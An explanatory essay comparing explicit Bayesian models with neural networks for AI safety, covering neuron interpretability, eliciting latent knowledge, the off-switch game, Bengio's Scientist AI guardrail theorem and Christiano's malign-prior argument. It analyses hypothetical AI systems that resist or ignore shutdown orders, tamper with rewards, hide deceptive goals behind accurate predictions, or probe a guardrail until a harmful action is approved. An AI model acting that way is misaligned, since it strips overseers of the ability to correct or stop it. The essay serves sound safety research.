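The explicit model of the production line contains three numbers, and an inspector can check each one separately. The inspector can open a random sample of parts to test the 1% defect rate, and run 1,000 good parts past the sensor to test the false-alarm rate. If the sensor flags about 200 of them instead of 50, the false-alarm rate has drifted from 0.05 to about 0.20. Correcting that number in the model lowers its answer from 0.154 to 0.043 and leaves the defect rate unchanged. The inspector can also see that the original answer was low because defective parts are rare.

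The network displays only the 0.15. A defect rate of 4% and a false-alarm rate of 21% would give the same output, so the inspector can't infer the assumptions from the output. Engineers can retrain the network, but they first need enough new records, and then have to test whether the retraining changed anything else.

### When explicit doesn't mean readable

This advantage shrinks as models grow. Suppose a Bayesian network has a million yes-or-no variables, each depending on five others. Each variable needs a table of 2⁵ = 32 probabilities, so the network has 32 million in total. Checking one every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 44 years. Software can help by finding the numbers that most affect a particular answer, but someone still has to think of the right question. People can also read an assumption without foreseeing its effects, as with the simple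 bell-curve prior that made Bayesian image networks fail on noisy pictures.

The variables in a learned model may not mean what their names suggest. Suppose an algorithm looks for a hidden cause that explains why two sensors often flag the same part. Defects set off both sensors, but so does oil. If 1% of parts are defective and another 4% are oily, the algorithm may learn a single hidden variable that is true for 5% of parts. If engineers name this variable "defective", the model can assign a 0.99 probability of being defective to a part that is only oily, and four out of five parts given such a high probability will not be defective. Opening some of the parts would expose the mistake, but people can't check every variable this way.

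In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a harder version of this problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge*. A network may represent facts that people can't observe, and people need a way to make it report those facts truthfully. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks normal. The network may represent the theft internally because this helps it predict the video, but people see only the video.

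They could train a second network, a reporter, to read the first one's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" But they can train it only on cases where they think they know the answer. On these cases, a reporter that reports what the first network's world model represents would do as well as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only when the video would fool people. If any such cases get into the training data, people will label them wrongly, which rewards the second kind of reporter. As with the birds and their backgrounds, a low training loss doesn't show that a network learned what people wanted.

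An explicit posterior doesn't by itself ensure that a variable tracks what its name describes. A variable named "the diamond is in the vault" might instead track whether a person would think the diamond is there. Its probabilities could be coherent, and calibrated on every case that people can check, yet wrong about a theft that people can't detect. Bengio hopes to avoid this by training a system to treat people's statements as evidence to explain rather than as answers to copy.

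### Are neural networks becoming more readable?

The comparison also depends on how hard neural networks are to read. Researchers long thought that most individual neurons were too confusing to study. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Many researchers therefore turned to *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks trained to split a model's activity into more readable parts.

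*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was largely a misreading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detected a V shape common to both. Other neurons in that network were confusing partly because of flaws in its design. Ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

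Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of the halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. But these figures depend on what counts as one job. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which Cammarata regards as one job that grew. Including weaker responses also adds topics. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to steam engines.

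Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran a stricter test of whether descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model, and another model used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions may be less useful for finding a rare neuron's activity in ordinary text. If the second model is right about 95% of both kinds of passage, and the neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, only about 2% of the passages it picks out will activate the neuron. This is because inactive passages are far more common, which is also why most flagged parts are good. More impressively, the researchers used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or parts of words).

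Anthropic published a similar reassessment in November 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

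Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's calculations can be described about as compactly with neurons as with the features that sparse autoencoders find. Reading the neurons may still not reveal everything in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, rather than in MLP neurons.

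### How far readable neurons get an inspector

Scale is a problem here too. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, an inspector would need about 100 working days to read the neurons behind one token in the largest model. Software can do most of this reading, but people then have to trust its output.

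Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. In effect, a claim about what a neuron does should be treated as a hypothesis that evidence could count against.

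Other researchers doubt that the new results change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Even if researchers knew what every neuron does, they might not be able to tell what probability a model assigns to a hypothesis. For example, researchers could describe many of the neurons that help Llama subtract, but each answer came from many small rules added together, and no single neuron represented a hypothesis and its probability.

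In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that readable neurons help auditors discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These neurons also detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap found a problem with correcting networks, however, since most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. By contrast, an engineer who replaces a false-alarm rate in an explicit model can at least be sure that the old number is gone.

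### Why an uncertain machine might let people decide

Correcting a system also requires that the system doesn't prevent the correction. An AI agent with a fixed goal may resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Soares and colleagues (2015) called agents *corrigible* if they tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, don't deceive their programmers, and tend to repair broken safety measures. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent's uncertainty about what people want can give it a reason not to disable its off switch.

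In the game, a robot is considering an act. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The act is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U. If the person knows U and chooses rationally, they will allow the act only when U is positive. The values of the robot's options are therefore

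act: E[U]  switch off: 0  defer: E[max(U, 0)]

Deferring is never worse than the other two options, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and zero. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot defers, the person allows the good act and stops the bad one, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The person's decision is valuable because it provides information that the robot lacks. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, provides no such information, so the robot would have no reason to permit it.

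Now suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to +10. Acting has an expected value of 9.7, and deferring has an expected value of 9.9 minus the penalty for asking. Before that penalty, asking gains only 0.2, which is the 1% chance of a bad act times the loss of 20 that the person would prevent. If the penalty is 0.5, the robot acts without asking.

Human error can have the same effect even if asking has no downside. If the person makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, deferring is worth about 9.4, and the robot again prefers to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler turn it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also studies robots that can't always trust the person to be rational. Both when the person is a toddler and when asking has a downside, it is reasonable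 for the robot to stop deferring if its probabilities are right.

### Confidence from a false model

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that an act is good, then learns that a supervisor approved a similar act. Supervisors are four times as likely to approve good acts as bad ones, so the odds that the act is good rise from 1.5:1 to 6:1, a probability of 0.86. But the approval appears in three reports, and the robot treats them as independent, as the production-line model did with copied sensor readings. It therefore multiplies the original odds by 4 three times and gets 96:1, a probability of 0.99.

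| Probability of +10 | Value of acting | Value of asking, at a cost of 0.5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, before the approval | −2.0 | 5.5 | Ask |
| 0.86, counting it once | 5.7 | 8.1 | Ask |
| 0.99, counting it three times | 9.7 | 9.4 | Act |

The robot stops asking because of a mistake the person could have corrected. It has no reason to expect such a mistake, because its model assigns zero probability to the reports sharing a source.

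*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes games in which no human instruction can correct the machine. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) problems, also called *assistance games*, a machine learns what a person wants while trying to help that person. In one of Carey's games, a safe act is worth 1, and a risky act is worth 2 in one situation and −50 in another. The situations are equally likely, and only the person knows which applies. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the machine calculates that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54.

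The faulty machine can learn from the person's orders which situation it is in, but it prefers the risky act in both. It also ignores an order to shut down, because shutting down is worth nothing. This loses 50 in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game. The other 95% of games can't make up for that loss, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, calls the general difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. A machine that defers to people only to gain information has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can from them, including how they would decide. This may be harmless if it has learned the right values. But if the right values were never among its hypotheses, it can become just as confident in the wrong ones. It will then treat an attempt to switch it off as a human error, when people most need the off switch to work.

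### Can better uncertainty fix it?

One reply is that the machine should stay uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a machine that estimates a person's preferences from what the person communicates. It proves that when the person isn't fully rational, the machine must be uncertain to leave its off switch working. Uncertainty alone may not be enough. The paper also raises the possibility of priors that favour deferring to people.

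In the example with the reports, the robot will keep asking as long as it gives a bad act a probability above 0.025, since it loses 0.5 by asking and 0.025 × 20 = 0.5. Engineers could therefore prevent that probability from falling below 0.025. But Bayes' rule has no such floor, so this would be an extra rule that overrides the posterior. The floor needed also depends on the robot's other estimates. If the robot thought a bad act would lose 5 instead of 20, asking at the floor would prevent an expected loss of only 0.125, which is less than 0.5, so it would act without asking.

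A machine can also test its model before relying on it. Carey describes a 2017 proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the machine follows orders for a set number of steps, then checks how well its model predicts those orders. This should catch a model that fits the early orders badly. But Carey argues that a machine protected against only some kinds of misspecification will remain incorrigible when others occur.

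Later results show that the guarantees depend on strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if it knows what the person values, knows everything the person observes, and can control whether it shuts down, and if the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that tracking uncertainty about the world, however accurately, doesn't give an agent a reason to shut down if it maximises a fixed, faulty reward that is positive for some catastrophes and zero for shutdown. If the agent can also tamper with its reward to get more than any honest outcome would give, it will prefer tampering to shutdown. The paper proposes making deference a separate value that takes priority over the task.

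Researchers also disagree about when a machine should obey. Some definitions of the shutdown problem require that the machine never try to cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement, because a machine that foresees its actions leading to a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. The paper also lets the desired behaviour vary with the circumstances. This accommodates the case of the toddler in the car, but someone has to specify the circumstances, and the machine has to recognise them correctly.

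### A switch that doesn't depend on the posterior

Carey's alternative is to hard-code the machine to shut down when told to. In the game with the sign error, the person can then order the safe act and, after it, a shutdown. This earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average, so the game is once again worth playing.

But the switch fails if the faulty machine can avoid situations where the person can use it. Rewarding the machine heavily for shutting down makes even a working machine shut down, so the machine does nothing useful. Another approach, *utility indifference*, gives the machine the reward it would have expected from continuing. In the simple version Carey tested, this worked if avoiding the switch slightly reduced the machine's reward. If avoiding it slightly increased the reward, perhaps because the machine could reuse the switch's parts, the faulty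 machine avoided it.

Despite these difficulties, Carey argues for a shutdown mechanism that depends on only one small, verified module working correctly, instead of an entire prior and reward function. Such a switch would also make an explicit posterior more useful for correction, because an engineer has to be able to stop the robot while it is still 99% sure that it is right. The engineer can then read the robot's calculation, see that it counted one approval three times, and change how it combines the reports.

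## Would an advanced AI trained to approximate a posterior be safe?

The robot in the off-switch game may resist correction because it has a goal and acts on its posterior to achieve it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead a system called *Scientist AI*, which would have no goals and only report probabilities. It would generate theories to explain its data, then answer questions by weighing those theories. People could use it for scientific research, to check what AI agents propose to do, and to help build more intelligent systems safely.

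According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build this kind of AI. The fullest safety argument so far is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (July 2026). The paper covers only one component, the predictor, which takes a statement and some context and outputs the probability that the statement is true.

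### Recording who said what

A model trained to predict text learns what people would write, including their mistakes and their attempts to persuade. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but software would first rewrite it to show where each claim came from. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The training data would record that Ptolemy made this claim, which is true even though the claim itself is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would appear as plain facts.

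Suppose a supplier writes, "We have not changed the alloy." The predictor assigns a prior probability of 0.7 to the alloy being unchanged. It assigns a probability of 0.95 to the supplier writing this sentence if the alloy is unchanged, and 0.6 if it has changed. The overall probability of the sentence is therefore 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845, and a model of text only has to get this number right. The probability that the alloy is unchanged, given the sentence, is 0.665/0.845 = 0.79. Scientist AI is meant to keep the probability that a sentence is written separate from the probability that it is true, so that people can ask for the second.

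Most data about people and politics consist of claims, with no record of which are true. So whenever the system explains why someone made a claim, the training requires it to consider whether the claim is true. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the verified facts mainly teach the network the format for statements about the world. People can then use that format to ask about subjects with few verified facts.

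It is uncertain whether the format will keep its meaning in those subjects. Bengio and colleagues argue that a statement used in many contexts has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions, so it would be hard for a network to give it a hidden meaning. But as in the example of the stolen diamond, a variable that tracked what careful people believe, rather than what is true, would fit nearly all the same evidence. They accept that their paper only partly solves the problem of getting a network to report what it knows. They list requirements for the rewriting software but do not supply a finished algorithm.

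### A fast answer and a slower one

The predictor can answer immediately, as an amortised network does, or reason through intermediate statements. A second network, the explainer, proposes statements that might be relevant, and the predictor estimates the probability of each.

Suppose someone asks whether the next batch will fail inspection, and the fast answer is 0.03. The explainer generates the statement "the supplier changed the alloy", which has a probability of 0.21 given the supplier's message. If the predictor gives a failure probability of 0.40 with a new alloy and 0.01 with the old one, the slower answer is 0.21 × 0.40 + 0.79 × 0.01 ≈ 0.092. The two answers differ, so at least one of these probabilities must be wrong, and training adjusts the network to reduce such inconsistencies. In practice, the explainer would generate many sets of statements, and the system would average over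 them.

A user can read the intermediate statements, which is an advantage over a bare number. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a misleading argument does little harm if the predictor evaluates it neutrally. Neutral evaluation protects against bad arguments better than against omissions. If the explainer's output leaves out the alloy, the slower answer may be no better than the fast one.

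### Training without reward for consequences

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose people trust a system that forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a probability below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, which then has a 5% chance of failing. If it publishes a higher probability, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be correct. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its future forecasts could learn to choose answers for their effects on the world. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such a system might even lie to get more computing power or make the world easier to predict.

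Scientist AI would instead train on a fixed set of past data. Developers could penalise the predictor for departing from the posterior, but they could not reward or select versions of it according to what happens when people use its answers. This rules out the usual kinds of reinforcement learning. It also rules out training several versions honestly and then keeping the one that produces the best results with customers.

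The predictor can still estimate the consequences of events, including those of its own forecasts. The question "If we published 5%, how probable would failure be?" has only one answer. Separate code then selects which forecast to publish, using rules that people can audit, such as preferring the self-consistent forecast with the lower predicted harm. A later training run can include events that follow the forecast as ordinary records. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these what-if questions is still an open problem.

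The formal version of this requirement is called *consequence invariance*. If future events can be swapped without changing the past or any of the prior's probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts influence its direction. Left and right are mirror images, so a predictor that respects this symmetry cannot steer the number to 10 from every starting point, because any pull towards 10 is matched by an equal pull towards −10 on the other side. But it could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image. The requirement applies to the training process rather than to each trained predictor, because an imperfect predictor will almost always break the symmetry somewhere. Bengio and colleagues say that the requirement is hard to test from a system's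 behaviour.

### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the separate code queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The code withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by at least a set limit. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.3% with it. The odds roughly triple, so the log odds rise by 1.1, and the code would withhold the answer if the limit were 0.5.

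People choose the limit and describe the harm in ordinary language. If the description is ambiguous, the predictor should spread its probability over the possible meanings, so a dangerous reading raises the estimated risk. The rule also assumes withholding an answer is the safe choice, which might be false in a medical emergency.

Small risks can accumulate even if every answer passes the check. If each answer raises the odds of harm by 1% and the effects compound, 500 answers multiply the odds by about 145, which would turn odds of 1:1,000 into about 1:7. The safety argument therefore holds only if a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable over the whole period of use.

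### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training will not reach the exact posterior, so it might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in precisely the cases that allow a disaster. The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues limits the chance of this:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen total. If all the networks that random initialisation could produce are sorted into narrow bands by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

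Suppose that at most two in a billion predictors in any loss band are dangerous, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. Then at every step of training, at most two in a million are dangerous in any band. The overall share therefore can't exceed two in a million either, even as training moves networks from high-loss bands to low-loss ones.

It is hard to show that C and R are small. If R is one in a billion and C is a billion, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies. According to the paper, nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice.

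The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and severe harm to 100 users occurs only if the guardrail misses the danger in 100 messages to each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

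If the errors are not independent, R could be much larger. Suppose one predictor in 100,000 misinterprets the signs of a worsening mental state, and this single fault causes all 10,000 errors. Then R is at least one in 100,000. Treating these errors as independent would repeat the mistake of the production-line model that counted copied sensor readings as separate evidence. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem when it says that the estimate weakens if the harmful errors hardly affect the training loss.

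The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions, so nothing directs training towards dangerous predictors. But networks have learned to classify birds by their backgrounds, even though training didn't reward the mistakes this caused. Similarly, if a simple rule for judging harm fits the training data but fails in the same way across many other cases, training could favour that rule and make C large. The theorem assumes that this effect is limited.

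| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior satisfies consequence invariance | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if training's enrichment of dangerous predictors is bounded |
| R is small for realistic harms | Supported by informal and geometric arguments |
| C is small | Supported by the lack of any reward for consequences |
| The predictor approaches the posterior with enough computing power | Assumed |
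| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with proposals for testing it |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior is safe over the whole period of use | Assumed, or to be checked for each use |

A weaker result holds without the assumption about C. If the predictor approaches the posterior and the posterior's own guardrail is safe, the system becomes safe as computing power grows without limit. This result doesn't apply to the imperfect predictors that people would use in practice.

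Researchers could also test the claim that R is small by searching for dangerous predictors at a given level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not establish it, because a random search could easily miss a rare kind of failure.

### What the bound leaves out

The theorem concerns hidden goals, or anything else in the predictor that produces a coordinated pattern of errors. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile users who design questions to fool the system, interactions between several predictors, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

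Another limit is that the theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by what would actually happen. If the posterior underestimates a hazard, a predictor that copies the posterior can cause harm without counting as dangerous. Similarly, a network that perfectly matched the production-line model's wrong answers after the sensor drifted would count as fully accurate by this standard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

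To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing public users to ask only about facts and barring questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. A separate copy of the system would filter out these questions and others likely to lead to serious harm.

### Listening to the most alarming hypothesis

Averaging over hypotheses can hide a serious danger that only one of them predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a more cautious rule, which allows an action only if every plausible hypothesis gives it an acceptably low risk. If one of these hypotheses is correct but all of them fit the data equally well, the highest estimate of harm among them can't be lower than the correct hypothesis's estimate.

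Suppose an AI agent wants to close a valve, and the acceptable risk of injury is 5%.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of injury |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe is empty | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The pipe is under low pressure | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The pipe is under high pressure | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The posterior predictive probability of injury is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.0145, so a guardrail that used this average would allow the action. A cautious guardrail instead uses the highest risk among the hypotheses plausible enough to count. The paper's main rule for choosing them ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable under the posterior and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the third hypothesis is excluded because its probability of 0.02 is below the required 0.05. The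 highest remaining risk is 0.02, and the guardrail allows the action. With α = 0.01, the third hypothesis is included, the highest risk is 0.60, and the guardrail blocks the action.

The guarantee holds because, if the data come from the true hypothesis, the expected value of 1 divided by that hypothesis's posterior probability never rises as data arrive. The posterior probability can still fall, but the chance that it ever drops below δ times the prior is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's prior, that hypothesis stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the true probability of harm is no higher than the guardrail's estimate.

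This holds even if the data are not independent, but the guarantee can require a very small α. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and people want the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α has to be below 0.0005. The guardrail must then include hypotheses with only about one two-thousandth of the posterior probability, and many harmless actions will have a high probability of harm under at least one of them. The paper also proves that a simpler rule eventually works if the data are independent. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by its probability of harm, then uses the probability of harm from the hypothesis with the highest product. In the valve example, this is the third hypothesis (0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012), so the rule blocks the action. But the proof doesn't show how much data is enough.

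Bengio and colleagues tested cautious guardrails in a simulated game with ten options. Each choice produced a reward and revealed something about the other options, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps, guardrails with a very small α rejected almost every choice, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With intermediate values of α, the cautious rule did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous choices. No setting clearly beat averaging, even though the game was simple enough for the computer to track every hypothesis.

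The cautious rule also helps when the data can't separate two hypotheses. Suppose one predicts whether harm happens and the other predicts whether anyone records it. They make the same predictions as long as the recording system works. An average might give most of the weight to the wrong one, but with a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the list. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

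All these guarantees require the true hypothesis to have a prior probability above zero. They also assume that a computer can find the plausible hypothesis under which harm is most likely before each action an agent takes, which is even harder than approximating the posterior.

### Hypotheses that predict well in order to mislead

Even a prior that includes the truth may give more weight to something dangerous. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 essay that this could happen with the *universal prior*, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program 20 bits shorter than another therefore starts out about a million times as probable.

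The intended hypothesis would be a program that contains the laws of physics and the location of the data, such as a particular camera at a particular time. Christiano describes an alternative program that simulates a different universe with simple laws, where intelligent beings evolve. These beings work out that someone might use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that they can influence those decisions by controlling the part of their universe that the program outputs. They predict the camera's data correctly until a false prediction would benefit them.

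This program only has to specify the laws of the beings' universe and where to read the output. The beings work out the rest, including which data matter to people. The honest program has to pick out the camera from everything else in the universe, which could take more bits. If so, the misleading program starts with the higher prior. Observations can't correct this until the misleading program makes its false prediction, because until then both programs predict them equally well and the ratio of their likelihoods stays at 1. By the time the prediction proves false, someone may have acted on it.

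The argument is speculative. Nobody can compute the universal prior, and nobody knows which of the two programs would be shorter. The simulated beings might also need an enormous amount of computation to predict our world, so a prior that penalises running time as well as length could favour the program that doesn't simulate them. But a similar worry applies to smaller systems. A learned hypothesis could contain a planning process that predicts well as a means to some other goal, and good predictions so far would not rule this out.

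### An imitator that asks for help

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed one response in a 2021 paper about a machine that learns to imitate a person. The paper is the formal work behind the online debate between Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy about Bayesian inference. The imitator keeps a list of the leading hypotheses about what the person would do, using much the same rule as the cautious guardrail. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person instead.

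| | Close the valve | Leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Imitator | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In this case, the imitator asks for help with probability 0.6. If all three hypotheses gave the same probabilities, the lowest probabilities would add up to 1 and the imitator wouldn't ask. A misleading hypothesis can assign a probability of 1 to a disastrous action, but the imitator won't take that action if an accurate hypothesis on the list assigns it a probability of 0. The misleading hypothesis can only trigger a request for help, and the person's response then counts as evidence against it.

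Cohen, Hutter and Nanda studied an AI that imitates a person and can ask that person for help. They proved that if an event would be unlikely with the person always acting, its probability is also limited when the imitator acts, and that the imitator asks for help less often over time. This answers part of Christiano's concern about hypotheses that make no errors until an error matters, because the imitator would ask for help at that point.

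But the honest hypothesis has to stay on the list. If a misleading hypothesis is 20 bits shorter and predicts equally well, the honest one has about a millionth of the misleading one's weight, so α has to be below about one in a million. The list could then contain a huge number of hypotheses, each able to trigger requests for help. The proof shows that these requests eventually become rare, but before then there could be far more than a person could answer. Hubinger's objection about how much computation this takes still applies, because the imitator would have to track all these hypotheses. A machine that imitates a person safely is also not necessarily much more capable than that person, although it could work faster.

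### Scientist AI's reply

According to the 2025 proposal, its prior will favour honest theories without hidden agendas. Christiano's argument directly challenges this by giving a reason why a hypothesis with a hidden agenda might be shorter.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without having malicious aims itself, just as a detective can reason about a murderer's plans without wanting to carry them out. If an explanation involving a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could discover it by asking the predictor what explains its data. That explanation would also imply that the agent will do harm, so the estimated risk would rise and the guardrail would withhold more answers. The remaining possibility is a malicious process hidden in the network's weights. Such a process would make the predictor depart from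 the posterior, so training would penalise it, and the bound on dangerous predictors is meant to cover it.

This reply works well when the malicious agent is part of the world the hypothesis describes, such as a fraudster whose actions explain some odd transactions. It works less well against Christiano's simulated beings, who are outside that world and choose what their hypothesis predicts about it. Their hypothesis could give a low probability of harm just when they wanted people to go ahead. If it dominated the posterior, asking for an explanation might also produce whatever answer the beings preferred. The bound would not help either, because it relies on the posterior's own estimates of danger.

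The paper gives two reasons why such hypotheses would have little weight. First, it argues that most possible causal models lack the coordinated structure needed for a harmful plan. But under a prior that favours short programs, a few short hypotheses can outweigh a vast number of longer ones. Second, it requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. This would exclude a law of nature that changes on a certain date, but not an agent that follows the same strategy throughout and behaves differently when the stakes change.

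Combining Scientist AI with the cautious rule from 2024 would give more protection. An average over hypotheses is unsafe if a misleading one has nearly all the weight, but the cautious rule only needs one that isn't misleading to remain on the list. The drawback is again the number of other hypotheses the rule would have to take into account.

### Can it be built in time?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours before the 2026 paper came out, questioned whether the system would be capable enough, since a system that only predicts cannot run experiments to learn how things work. He added that earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and needed much more training before they could act competently. Bengio replied that the predictor could learn from records of other agents' actions, and that a system built on top of it could choose informative experiments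 while the guardrail blocked harmful ones. He also expects better reasoning to make Scientist AI more capable than current models, particularly under distribution shift. Wiblin doubted this, because AI companies would presumably invest more in the approach if it improved performance. Bengio answered that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics and were too busy competing to try a different approach.

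Wiblin also asked whether a network trained on verified facts in mathematics and science would work in psychology or politics. Bengio expects it to fail safely, by giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. An accurate posterior would give such probabilities when there is too little evidence, but real networks often don't. When the networks trained on orbits were tested on forces, their output didn't indicate that it was unreliable, so researchers would have to test whether this network's output does.

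Another difficulty is that people want agents. They can easily turn a predictor into one by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, but this creates pressure to find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000 and its errors are independent. An agent that tries 5,000 harmful actions then has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio accepts that no imperfect guardrail can withstand an agent trained to defeat it. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail as one network and keeping the agent away from cases where the guardrail is uncertain. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover this design.

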